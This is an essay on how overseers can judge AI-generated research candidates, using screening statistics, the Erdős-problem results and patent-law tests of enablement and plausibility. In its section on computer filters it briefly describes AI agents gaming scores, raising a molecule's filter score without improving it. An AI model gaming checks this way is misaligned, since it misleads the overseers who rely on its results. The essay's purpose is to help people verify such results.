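# What counts as a verified contribution when AI proposes thousands of research candidates

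## Why thousands of candidates are not thousands of results

Scientists have long used artificial intelligence to analyse data, and they now also use it to propose what to look for. Systems built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text that can write and reason in words and code) suggest hypotheses about diseases and attempt proofs, and more specialised models design molecules and materials. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures. Someone still has to make a crystal and measure it to learn whether the prediction was right.

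A candidate is one proposed hypothesis, molecule, material, proof or experiment that somebody could check. The candidate set is all the candidates a system produced for one question, including those it ranked low. The overseer is the person or body, such as a laboratory head, funder or journal, that decides which candidates to test, which to accept and whom to credit.

Verification means finding out whether a candidate is true or does what its proposer claims. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) defines it as validating a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, which may be theoretical axioms or data. The verifier, meaning whatever does the checking, can therefore be a program that tests each step of a proof, a simulation, a laboratory assay, a human expert or another AI model. Passing one of these checks is very different from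 passing another. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright points out that physics relies on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, while medicine may need clinical trials, and that no single framework covers every claim.

So far, AI has proposed candidates much faster than experiments have confirmed them. In its review of 2025, Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

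### From proposal to confirmed result

Most searches go through the same steps: generate, filter by computer, rank, test, confirm.

After generation, the overseer knows only that a system produced the candidate. The explanation that comes with it is weaker evidence of merit than it seems. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems that carry out research, cites evidence that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent merit than human ideas do when put into practice.

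A computer filter then screens the candidates. It may be a simulation, a model trained on earlier measurements or a simple rule about molecular structure, and it has to use little enough computing power to run on every candidate. A candidate that passes is consistent with the theory or data built into the filter. Tomašev and colleagues are wary of inferring more than that, because simulations are often crude approximations and AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) are good at finding solutions that score well but miss the purpose. They would use simulations to discard candidates, but not to replace experiments. The concern is greatest when one system both designs the candidates and receives the filter's scores, because it can then raise a molecule's score without improving the molecule.

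There is rarely money to test every surviving candidate, so researchers rank them, but ranking adds no new fact about any of them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on how AI agents are changing research, makes this point about the company's own AlphaEvolve. The program generates solutions in code, keeps the highest scorers and uses them to produce new ones. In fields such as materials, its top scorers are "leads, not final results", because a chemist still has to make the promising catalyst and measure it in the lab.

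Testing produces the first empirical evidence about a candidate. A candidate that passes a stated test is a hit, but its apparent effect may not be real. In high-throughput drug screening, a laboratory runs one quick test on a very large library of compounds, then retests the hits in a confirmatory screen. Boldini, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery*, gathered 17 public screens with comparable data from both rounds. The share of hits that failed the second round ranged from 11% to 91% across the screens. They left out screens where the share was below 5% or above 95%, so the full range is presumably wider. Some compounds fluoresce on their own, clump together or interfere with the assay's chemistry, and any of these can look like the effect the chemists want.

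Confirmation checks for those failures. *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia*, a review of the routine, describes chemists retesting each active compound at up to ten concentrations to see whether the effect rises with the dose, as expected. They also check the records of other screens, and drop the compound or move it down the list if it seems to act on everything. Then they buy a few representative compounds again as fresh powder, to guard against spoiled samples. The final list is much shorter, and the share of the original hits that turn out to be real is the precision of the first test.

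Four evidence levels distinguish these states. A candidate supported only by a system's output is a bare assertion. It becomes a reasoned prediction when a filter or an argument gives some checkable reason to expect it to work. A hit is a tested result. It becomes an independently confirmed result, the top level, when someone other than the first tester reaches the same result, or at least when it is reproduced with a method that does not share the first method's weaknesses. A high rank moves a candidate up the queue but does not change its evidence level.

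Turning a candidate into a verified result is much harder in some fields than in others. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and in the search for better programs, a computer can check a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as it appears. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

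### Four questions inside the word "verified"

Someone who calls a candidate verified may mean that it is true, new, useful or reproducible. In practice, a candidate can have some of these properties without the others, and the clearest example is from mathematics, where checking is supposed to be easy.

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has catalogued on a public website. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site then listed as open. The agent's own checker picked out 212 responses as potentially correct. Human mathematicians set aside 12 of those as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

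| Finding | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Of those 13, seemingly new | 5 |

If correctness were the only test, 63 candidates would have counted as successes. But 50 of them proved a statement that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one, because the wording on the site or in the original paper was loose or because the agent misinterpreted a technical term. A formal proof checker would not have caught this, since it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given.

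Checking for novelty reduced the number again, because eight of the 13 meaningful answers turned out to have solutions already in the literature. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the figure fell to five as they and outside experts searched older papers. It may fall further, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written in November, credits the same study with four. Feng and colleagues found this literature search harder than checking the mathematics.

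The team's own experts judged that none of the five amounted to a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. In medicine, too, a molecule can do exactly what its designers predicted and still be of little use because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, a new drug has to compete with a growing number of existing ones.

Published systems do worst on reproducibility. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in computing. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to repeat a run. Also, only 38% reported any method of checking novelty. This novelty figure is less reliable than the figure for seeds and logs, because the survey's two coders agreed less often on novelty checks than on what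 each system had released.

Checking a result is also different from repeating the search that produced it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It included a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, described it as "apparently" settled but had yet to complete its own evaluation. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains that outsiders can inspect the manuscript and the formal proof but cannot readily repeat the search, because the model that found them is internal to OpenAI. This hardly matters for accepting that one theorem, but it matters a good deal for judging the next thousand candidates from the same system,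 because the record of failed attempts is the best guide to how often the system is right.

AI systems have improved in the year since the Erdős runs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, gives machine-checked proofs for all ten of its results, on problems that matter to working mathematicians. The four questions are still necessary, though, and results are still hard to count. In October OpenAI published a catalogue of 719 mathematical manuscripts, produced from roughly 4,000 problems. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families, since one result may appear with its supporting arguments, its consequences and alternative proofs. Three of the manuscripts relied on the same construction, and OpenAI soon withdrew all three because of a sign error in it.

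### What cheap proposals change for the overseer

Google DeepMind's essay, which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, builds on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjecture and refutation. AI agents have made conjectures abundant and relatively cheap, but refutation is still slow and costly because it needs equipment, staff and institutions. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and at an early stage, and they don't make cell lines grow faster. The essay concludes that the gap between producing conjectures and testing them is widening in most disciplines. It treats mathematics as the main exception, though Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, foresees "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

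The company builds these agents and is investing in automated laboratories, so it stands to gain if governments follow its advice and pay for more testing capacity. But Cornelio and colleagues, who work at Samsung, IBM and Imperial College, describe the same bottleneck. Hall reports similar evidence in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In a survey of 637 scientists, 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages such as experiments. Google and MIT ran the survey through online panels, which may have included too many heavy users of AI, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

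Backlogs are the visible part of the change. A less visible part is the subject of Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, a position paper. Producing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise, labour and time, and this expense worked as a rough filter: few people would go to such trouble for a claim they had not thought about. Peer review, citation and the prestige of journals all grew up behind that filter and depended on it. AI has removed much of the expense of producing a paper while the expense of checking one has stayed roughly where it was. The total burden is the cost of checking each paper multiplied by the number of papers, and reviewers can carry only so much of it. Better AI will not necessarily restore the balance, in Ma's view, because careless or dishonest authors can go on using whatever tools produce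 plausible text. (Ma's remedy is to have authors record their claims and evidence in a form that is cheaper to check.)

There is decent evidence that the old signals of quality are failing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints and found that researchers who adopted language models went on to post between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. The study cannot show that AI caused either pattern, and its data stop in June 2024, before the current generation of models. The largest gains in output went to researchers with Asian names, many of them presumably writing in a second language, which suggests that the old filter had been screening for fluent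 English as well as careful thought.

Ma's argument is weakest where a machine can do the checking. Ma also treats validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claim, as often the hardest thing to check, but on the Erdős problems checking novelty took the most work. Drug chemists long ago lost the protection of having each proposal take effort to produce. Several of the screens that Boldini and colleagues collected had each tested more than 300,000 compounds, and nobody had thought hard about most of them. Drug chemists manage because they treat a hit as the start of an inquiry and budget for a second round of testing.

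Overseers elsewhere now have to learn the same habit. When proposals were hard to produce, an overseer could read each one and assume that its author had already discarded worse ideas. Neither is possible with thousands of proposals. Most spending decisions come before there is any laboratory evidence, and they depend on facts that a single good proposal does not reveal, such as how many candidates the system generated and what happened to the ones left out.

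### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an AI system has proposed 10,000 molecules for one purpose, and a laboratory has to find the ones that work.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | 10,000 molecules |
| Real candidates (those with the claimed effect) | 100 |
| Computer filter | passes 80% of the real candidates and 5% of the others |
| Budget | 200 first laboratory tests at $2,000 each |
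| Assay | detects 90% of the real candidates it tests and wrongly passes 5% of the rest |

The base rate is the share of real candidates before any checking, here 1%. A real overseer would have to estimate it from earlier searches. The figure is plausible, since *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia* puts the hit rate in a first screen at 0.1% to 4% of compounds. Some of those hits are false, so 1% is probably on the high side for a library of unselected compounds, though a good generator could produce a higher share.

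People use the phrase "false positive rate" for two different quantities. In the example, the assay's 5% is the share of unreal candidates that it lets through. Boldini and colleagues use the phrase for the share of hits that later fail, which can be a very different number. In the worst of their 17 screens, 1,262 of 214,071 compounds were hits and 91% of those hits failed, yet the failures made up only about half of one percent of all the compounds tested. By that standard, an assay that wrongly passes 5% is poor, and a laboratory with a better assay should substitute its own number.

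### Why patent law is a useful model

The laboratory in the example will have to decide what to say about molecules it has tested once and thousands it has not tested at all. The same problem has long come up in patent law. Inventors tend to file early to get ahead of rivals, and a chemist who has made a handful of compounds may claim a whole class of them. The examiner does not repeat the experiments, so the decision about how much the applicant is entitled to claim rests on the document and on what experts in the field already know.

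Two tests in patent law bear directly on candidate sets. Enablement requires a patent to disclose enough for a skilled person to make and use everything it claims without undue experimentation. Plausibility, a mainly European test, requires that the application gave some reason, when it was filed, to believe in the effect it claims. Courts have applied these tests in disputes over large sums of money and had to explain their reasoning in writing, so an overseer can learn from their decisions.

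## Deciding how much a set of examples supports: the enablement test

A rival can often get around a patent on one molecule by altering it slightly, so applicants try to claim the whole class. US law allows this if the patent's description (its "specification") meets the enablement requirement.

The requirement goes back to the Patent Act of 1790 and rests on a bargain. The inventor gets a temporary monopoly, and the public gets instructions that anyone can follow once the monopoly ends. If the claim covers more than the instructions do, the inventor gets a monopoly on something the public never received instructions for. The leading recent decision is the US Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court, "The more one claims, the more one must enable."

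The instructions can leave some things out. Courts expect a skilled reader to do some experiments, and they object only when the amount is "undue", or unreasonable.

### What makes experimentation undue

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, listed eight considerations in *In re Wands* (1988). The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains them in *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of its manual for examiners. After *Amgen*, the USPTO confirmed in its *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) that examiners should keep using them in every field.

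| Wands factor | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| Breadth of the claims | How large and varied a class the applicant wants |
| Nature of the invention | What sort of thing it is, and which field's methods apply |
| State of the prior art | What the field already knew on the filing date |
| Level of ordinary skill | How capable a typical practitioner is |
| Predictability of the art | Whether knowing how one member behaves lets a practitioner foresee how another will |
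| Direction from the inventor | How much the document helps a reader decide what to try |
| Working examples | What the applicant actually made and tested |
| Quantity of experimentation | How much work remains for the reader |

There is no formula for combining the factors, and an examiner can't decide on one and ignore the rest. Predictability matters a great deal, though. A single example may support a broad claim for a mechanical or electrical device, because an engineer can foresee what changing a part will do, but it usually can't in chemistry and biology, where the effects of a change are harder to predict.

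The manual cites a case in which the cost and length of the studies, about $50,000 and 6 to 12 months, did not by themselves make the experimentation undue. The applicant in *Wands* won even though finding the antibodies, which detected hepatitis B, took a good deal of screening. The methods were well known, and the applicant had run the entire procedure three times and obtained at least one suitable antibody each time. That record is more useful than a list of successful antibodies because it shows how often the procedure works.

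Patent examiners have to accept that a specification enables its claims unless they have a reason to doubt it. This presumption is tolerable partly because an applicant who presents a predicted result as a real experiment can be accused of misconduct. A language model that does the same faces no such risk, so an overseer should put the burden of proof on the proposer of an AI-generated candidate set from the start.

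### Amgen v. Sanofi: 26 antibodies and millions more

PCSK9 is a protein that breaks down the receptors that clear LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood. Antibodies that bind to the right part of PCSK9 prevent this. Amgen and Sanofi each sold such an antibody as a drug, and each held a patent that identified its antibody by amino acid sequence. The dispute was over two other patents, which Amgen obtained in 2014. They claimed every antibody that binds to particular amino acids on PCSK9 and blocks PCSK9 from binding to the receptors.

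Amgen had disclosed the sequences of 26 such antibodies. Sanofi argued that the claims covered potentially millions more. To reach those, Amgen offered two methods:

- The "roadmap" told scientists to generate a range of antibodies, test which ones bind to PCSK9, test which of those bind to the right region, and then test which of those block the receptors.
- "Conservative substitution" told them to start with an antibody that works, swap some of its amino acids for others with similar properties, and test whether the new version works too.

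The Court called these methods "little more than two research assignments". The roadmap was the trial-and-error process Amgen had used to find its own antibodies. Scientists could not reliably predict the effect of changing even one amino acid, so with either method they had to test the antibodies to learn which would pass.

The size of the class did not decide the case. Amgen complained that the lower court had counted the time needed to make every member. Fed Circuit Blog's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi, Aventisub LLC* quotes the Supreme Court agreeing that this would be the wrong measure, but doubting that the lower court had used it. A short disclosure can support a very large class. Gorsuch wrote that a few examples may be enough if the applicant also discloses "some general quality" that runs through the class and makes it fit for the purpose.

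The phrase comes from an 1895 case about light bulbs. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a filament of carbonized paper and claimed the use of every fibrous and textile material for filaments. After a long search, Thomas Edison's team found that one Japanese bamboo worked especially well because its fibres ran more nearly parallel than those of other woods. Sawyer and Man lost, but the Court said their claim might have stood if they had identified a quality common to fibrous materials that made them suitable for filaments. Parallel fibres are a fair example of what such a quality could be, since anyone can check for them before making the lamp.

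Amgen's claims also defined the class by what its members do, a practice overseers will often see. An antibody that fails is not in the class of "every antibody that binds and blocks", so the statement that all members work is true by definition and doesn't help anyone find one. An AI system's claim about "the molecules in this family that inhibit the enzyme" has the same defect. An overseer should ask for a class whose membership anyone can determine before testing, such as a numbered list or a chemical structure.

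### Wyeth v. Abbott: routine tests, too many of them

An earlier Federal Circuit decision suggests that Amgen could not have won even if its tests had been easy. Wyeth had patented the use of rapamycin to stop arteries from narrowing again after a surgeon opens them with a balloon. It disclosed one compound, sirolimus, but its claims covered any compound with the same central ring and the same effects on the body. In *Wyeth v. Abbott Laboratories*, Judge Moore (2013) accepted much of Wyeth's case for the sake of argument, including that the tests were routine and that only fairly small molecules could work. That still left at least tens of thousands of candidates. Chemists would have to make and test each one, and Wyeth's own expert conceded that each test would take technicians weeks. At two weeks per test, 10,000 compounds would take one technician nearly 400 years.

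The court held that this was excessive, even if each step was ordinary. Wyeth had not indicated which changes to sirolimus would preserve its effects, and one of its scientists had testified that "until you test [compounds], you really can't tell whether they work or not".

In a commentary on the case, Williams wondered whether the result would have changed if all the known members of the class had worked, or only half. The opinion contains a partial answer. Wyeth asserted that four other compounds with the same ring, all known when it filed, had the claimed effects, and Moore accepted Wyeth's account of the field as true. On that account, all five known compounds, including sirolimus, worked, but Wyeth still lost. I think a statistician would also have been uneasy about generalizing from those five to the whole class.

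 Nobody had drawn those five at random from the tens of thousands, so their record was a poor guide to the rest.

### Wyeth v. AstraZeneca: from cells to patients

Examples can also fall short because they show a different effect from the one claimed. Wyeth lost again on 9 July 2026, in a case about lung cancers that had become resistant to two older drugs. Its patents claimed treating patients with a daily "unit dosage" of any compound that binds irreversibly to a certain spot on a protein called EGFR. A jury had awarded Wyeth $107.5 million against AstraZeneca, which sells such a drug, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. Judge Lourie (2026), writing for the Federal Circuit in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP*, upheld the trial judge's ruling.

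Wyeth had disclosed three compounds and shown that they killed cancer cells in laboratory dishes. It had no working example of a daily dose for a person, only a projected range of about 1 to 1,000 mg a day, and it did not explain where the range came from or how to choose a dose within it. Wyeth did not rebut AstraZeneca's evidence that, for two of the three compounds, every effective dose in the range was more than patients could tolerate. On the scale of four evidence levels, Wyeth had a tested result about cells and little more than a bare assertion about dosing patients.

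Laboratory data can still support a medical claim after this decision. Lourie acknowledged that applicants commonly claim treatments without clinical data, and the problem here was that the claims specifically required a dose suitable for daily use in patients. Under the USPTO manual, a test in cells or animals counts as a working example if people in the field regard it as reasonably correlated with the claimed use. The National Law Review points out that the same court had reversed the same kind of judgment three months earlier in *Teva v. Eli Lilly*. Still, the law firm Cooley's *Enablement Risks for Method of Treatment Claims After Wyeth v. AstraZeneca* (2026) describes a trend towards closer scrutiny of life-science patents since *Amgen*.

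The patent lawyers Helm and Murray (2026) describe a tension in how companies argue these cases in *Fed. Circ. In July*. Companies stress how unpredictable the field is when they need to show that an invention was not obvious, but when they defend a thin disclosure, they say that any skilled person could fill in the rest by routine work. People presenting AI discoveries face the same temptation, so an overseer should hold them to one account of how predictable the field is.

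### The separate demand for a use

A chemist may know how to make a compound but not what it is good for, which US patent law treats as a separate failing, a lack of utility. In the US Supreme Court case *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), Manson sought a patent on a process for making certain steroids. He submitted an article showing that similar steroids inhibited tumours, but the Patent Office's appeal board was not persuaded, according to Quimbee's *Brenner v. Manson*. The Supreme Court sided with the Patent Office. According to Lexplug's summary of the case, the Court required a specific and substantial benefit in a currently available form, and being an object of scientific research did not count.

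An overseer can borrow half of this. Resemblance to something useful does not show that a candidate is useful, and AI systems offer that argument readily. But the Court was deciding whether to grant a monopoly, and a laboratory has no reason to discard a molecule because its only present use is in research. It should record the molecule as a research lead and leave out any claim about treating disease. (Later courts linked the demand for a use to enablement in *Rasmusson* and the '318 patent case, both about treatments that nobody had adequately tested.)

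### Four questions to ask about a candidate set

The eight factors reduce to four questions when the claim concerns a set of AI-generated candidates.

A count of the members tested has to include the failures. In *Enzo Biochem v. Calgene*, a case in the USPTO manual, the inventors had controlled three genes in the bacterium *E. coli* and claimed a method for a broad range of organisms. The court counted their own failed attempts on other genes and in other cells against them.

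How much the examples support also depends on whether the tested members were representative. In the running example, the computer filter passes 575 of the 10,000 molecules, 80 of them real. If the laboratory tests a random sample of those 575, it will find that about 14% are real. That rate can't be relied on for the 9,425 molecules that the filter rejected, of which only 20, about 0.2%, are real. Examples can also cluster at one end of a range. In *Medytox v. Galderma*, which the USPTO guidelines summarise, the claim covered treatments to which 50% to 100% of patients responded, but the patent board found that a skilled reader could not achieve a response rate above 62% without undue experimentation.

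The successful examples should share a property that a chemist can observe before running the test and that most of the failures lack. A good way to check whether the property predicts success is to hold back some members of the set, use the property to predict how they will do, and then test them. An explanation that somebody wrote after seeing the results has not been tested this way.

The last question is how much work the next person still has to do, which is easiest to measure in tests per success. If one member in ten works and nothing distinguishes it beforehand, a user will need ten tests on average to find one. At the running example's price of $2,000 a test, that costs $20,000. The cost rises to $2 million if one in a thousand works.

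### Twenty-six successes in a class of a million

Suppose an AI system lists a million molecules, and its developer reports that 26 of them work and claims that the whole class works. *Amgen* also had 26 successes, but here the class is a fixed list that may contain failures.

If the developer picked the 26 by hand, the only firm conclusion is that at least 26 of the million work. The developer may have tested 26 molecules or 26,000. The successes may all be close relatives of one good molecule. No calculation can correct for this, because the result depends on how the developer chose the molecules, which only the developer knows.

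Now suppose the developer drew molecules at random from the list, tested them and reported every failure. The share of the sample that works is then an estimate of the share of the class that works. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each case, which means that about 95% of intervals calculated this way from such samples would contain the true share.

| Molecules tested at random | Successes | Failures | Likely share of the class that works | Likely number in the million |
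|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 26 | 0 | 87% to 100% | 870,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 260 | 26 | 234 | 7% to 14% | 70,000 to 140,000 |
| 2,600 | 26 | 2,574 | 0.7% to 1.5% | 7,000 to 15,000 |
| 26,000 | 26 | 25,974 | 0.07% to 0.15% | 700 to 1,500 |

The same 26 successes could come from a class in which nearly everything works or from one in which almost nothing does. The rows differ in the number of failures, which a list of successes omits. The size of the class hardly matters. If 26 randomly chosen members were tested and all worked, the result would support the same range of percentages for a class of 10,000.

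Even the top row does not show that every molecule works. If 87% of the class worked, 26 straight successes would still happen about one time in forty, so as many as 130,000 failures could remain. To raise the lower limit to 99%, the developer would need roughly 370 random tests without a failure. A lower limit of 87% is good support for the claim that most of these molecules work, but not for the claim that all of them do. Patent law tolerates some failures within a class, but as Lourie noted, quoting an earlier decision, a claim may be invalid if there are so many that a reader would need undue experimentation.

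The table also assumes that the 26 successes are confirmed. If no molecule in a class worked, an assay that wrongly passed 5% of useless molecules would still produce about 130 hits in 2,600 tests.

An overseer can test an AI system's candidates at random because the system produces a list of them. A patent examiner could not do this with Amgen's class of antibodies, because no list of its members existed. But random testing is an expensive way to find real candidates when they are rare. In the running example, 200 molecules drawn at random from all 10,000 would include about two real ones. A laboratory that mainly wants to find good molecules will therefore spend most of its budget on candidates chosen another way, and should then limit its claims to the part of the set that it sampled.

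### Whether prediction tools make broad claims easier to support

At the *Amgen* trial, Amgen's expert testified that scientists could not yet work out an antibody's three-dimensional structure from its sequence, and added, "It's going to get a Nobel Prize for somebody at some point." In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins from their sequences.

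It would be odd if this made no difference to enablement, and existing law leaves room for it. The USPTO manual says that the more predictable a field is, the less an applicant has to spell out, and that a disclosure too thin for one filing date might be adequate a few years later. If any competent chemist can run a model that reliably picks out the working members of a class, a few examples and the name of the model might teach the reader to find the rest. The model would be doing the job of the "general quality" in the light-bulb case. (It could not rescue an older patent, since courts judge enablement by what the field knew on the filing date.)

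Even with a prediction, each member of the class still has to be tested. A predicted structure does not establish that an antibody binds in the right place, let alone that it blocks the receptor. A scientist who generates antibodies by computer, ranks them and tests the best is still following Amgen's roadmap, with a better first step. Prediction tools also make people want to claim larger classes, so the number of untested members can grow even as the predictions improve.

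The reply is right about unproven models, but a prediction can sometimes stand in for a test. Nobody tests every member of a class, even in predictable fields. Whether a prediction is good enough depends on how often the model is right about members like the ones in the claim, which a laboratory can measure by testing a random sample of the model's picks. Suppose a model selects 10,000 molecules from the million, and 90% of a large random sample of them work. A user can then expect to find a working molecule in one or two tests, which is a modest burden by any of the standards above. If only 5% work, the user needs about twenty tests per success. In both cases the sample supports a claim only about the 10,000 selected molecules, because the other 990,000 remain untested.

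## Deciding whether an untested candidate has enough behind it: the plausibility test

Random sampling shows what fraction of a large set of candidates works, but it can't settle whether a particular untested molecule does. Most of what an AI system proposes is untested when the overseer first sees it. Each molecule comes with a claim and perhaps an argument.

The overseer has to decide whether the molecule is worth testing and, separately, whether its proposer deserves any recognition. Patent courts make only the second decision, but they have made it many times for drugs and have explained in detail in their judgments how a prediction differs from a guess.

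### Two American guesses that came too early

Finasteride blocks an enzyme that turns testosterone into the more potent hormone DHT. Because high levels of DHT are associated with prostate cancer, Gary Rasmusson and Glenn Reynolds applied in April 1987 for a US patent on treating the disease with finasteride. They had no data on whether it worked. SmithKline had competing claims with a filing date of June 1990, so the Federal Circuit had to decide whether Rasmusson could claim priority from his early applications.

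Rasmusson pointed out that other drugs that blocked the enzyme had already worked against prostate cancer. But those drugs also kept testosterone from reaching its receptors, which finasteride does not do. If testosterone was driving the cancer, their success was no evidence that finasteride would work, and specialists still considered that question unsettled in 1991 and 1992. The patent board gave Rasmusson a priority date of June 1995, after a doctor had reported at a conference that finasteride had been used successfully as a treatment, and the court agreed with the board.

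Rasmusson had argued that it should be enough if the treatment was "not implausible". Judge Bryson (2005), in *Gary H. Rasmusson and Glenn F. Reynolds v. SmithKline Beecham Corporation*, replied that people could then patent "little more than respectable guesses as to the likelihood of their success". When a guess came true, the guesser would collect the reward instead of whoever had shown that the treatment worked. (The court also held that Rasmusson's published European application could still count as prior art against SmithKline, an asymmetry that matters again in *Agilent v. Synthego*, a later dispute about credit.)

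The other case concerned galantamine, a drug that raises the level of acetylcholine, a chemical neurons use to signal to each other. People with Alzheimer's disease have too little acetylcholine. In January 1986 Bonnie Davis applied to patent galantamine as a treatment for the disease, in a document of just over one page. Davis summarised six papers in which researchers had given the drug to people or animals, and described an animal test that could check the idea. Encouraging results from such tests arrived in July 1987, two months after the patent was granted. US regulators approved the drug in 2001.

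Davis's patent still failed. When the patent examiner objected that earlier papers made the idea obvious, Davis replied that it would be "baseless" to predict a benefit from them, because the animals they studied had normal brains. Years later Janssen, which had licensed the patent, needed the same papers to show that the prediction was reasonable. Its expert testified that Davis had "connected the dots", but the judges could not find that connection in the patent. The Federal Circuit ruled in *In re '318 Patent Infringement Litigation* (2009) that Davis had offered a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, which was not enough to support a patent.

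Judge Gajarsa dissented, arguing that a specialist might have understood the reasoning from Davis's choice of papers and that the trial court should find out. He also warned that the majority was close to requiring a finished experiment. His worry has some basis, because the majority knew of no case in which reasoning alone had established that a drug was useful, although the patent office's manual allows for it. But Davis could have answered most of the majority's objection with a paragraph explaining why the six papers mattered.

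### Warner-Lambert and the "reasonable prospect"

European courts do use the word "plausibility", which Bryson rejected, although it does not appear in the European Patent Convention. Foss-Solbrekk, Aboy and Minssen explain in *Balancing Disclosure and Protection* that the appeal boards of the European Patent Office (EPO) developed the plausibility requirement because applicants were claiming whole families of chemicals on little evidence.

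The UK Supreme Court gave the fullest account of the plausibility test in *Warner-Lambert v Generics* (2018). Warner-Lambert, a Pfizer company, sells pregabalin. Its first patent concerned treating epilepsy and other seizure disorders. A second patent, dating from 1996, claimed the drug's use against pain. The commercially important claim covered neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the nervous system.

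The patent's evidence came from rats. In the main test, researchers inject an irritant into a rat's paw and record how long the animal spends licking or biting it over the next hour. Roughly the first ten minutes reflect pain from the injection, and the rest reflects inflammation. Pregabalin reduced the inflammatory pain. Two other tests covered inflammation and pain after surgery. The patent also named two established rat models of neuropathic pain but contained no data from either.

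Warner-Lambert linked inflammatory pain to neuropathic pain through central sensitisation, a process in which the spinal cord amplifies pain signals. It plays a part in inflammatory pain and in neuropathic pain that starts outside the brain and spinal cord. The trial judge thought this just enough to make the claim plausible for that kind of neuropathic pain. Three of the five Supreme Court justices disagreed. Lord Sumption pointed out that a shared process supports the claim only if the drug acts on that process, and nothing in the patent or in common knowledge suggested that pregabalin did. The drug might have acted on some other part of the inflammation.

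The UK Supreme Court majority required support that would make a specialist think there was a "reasonable prospect" that the claim was true. An applicant can supply this without experiments by reasoning from a known property of the drug, but the reasoning must concern a mechanism specifically involved in the disease. The reasoning must also come from the patent, read with what specialists already know, and cover everything claimed. An idea that is worth trying may qualify only if there is a stated scientific reason to try it.

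Two decisions by EPO appeal boards, made two days apart in February 2017, show how far reasoning can substitute for test results. Both concerned patents on the cancer drug dasatinib that contained no measured results. One board rejected a patent on the compound, which stated only that the compounds in its examples had "shown activity" in one or more assays. The other upheld a patent on using dasatinib against a form of leukaemia. Specialists already knew that blocking certain enzymes treats that leukaemia, and dasatinib resembled a drug that did so successfully. A specialist could check both facts. A patent on treating post-traumatic stress disorder with cyclobenzaprine failed because the applicant could point only to the drug's known benefit for sleep in other conditions.

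Lord Hodge and Lord Mance thought the majority's standard too high. Hodge would have allowed later results to support a prediction that had some basis in the patent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2019) notes that part of the disagreement is only apparent, since Hodge objected to requiring experimental evidence, which Sumption had not required. The judges still disagreed about how strong the reason must be, and the minority could point out that pregabalin does work for neuropathic pain and that European regulators approved it for that use in 2004 and 2006.

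That outcome is weaker evidence against the majority than it looks. As Sumption observed, nobody litigates over a medicine that has no commercial value, so the drugs in these disputes have nearly always turned out to work. The court reports therefore contain guesses that came true and leave out the far larger number that didn't. An overseer has to deal with both kinds, and in the running example 9,900 of the 10,000 molecules do not have the claimed effect.

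### Evidence that arrives after the claim

A proposer may have little evidence at first but good data later. In 2023 the Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest judicial body, considered when such later data can count. The case, G 2/21, was about mixtures of insecticides that Sumitomo claimed killed more insects than the ingredients' separate effects would predict. If one ingredient kills 50% of the insects and the other 40%, the expected figure for the mixture is 70%, because the second kills 40% of the half that survive the first. Sumitomo's crucial evidence that its mixtures did better than predicted came after it had filed its patent application.

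The European Patent Office's *Reliance on a purported technical effect for inventive step (plausibility)* (2023) holds that a board may not ignore such data merely because it is late. An applicant can rely on an effect on two conditions, which the Board applies through the eyes of a specialist reading the original application:

- The effect must be "encompassed by the technical teaching" of that application.
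- The "same originally disclosed invention" must embody it.

Roughly, later data may prove something the application was already about, but it cannot turn the application into a different invention.

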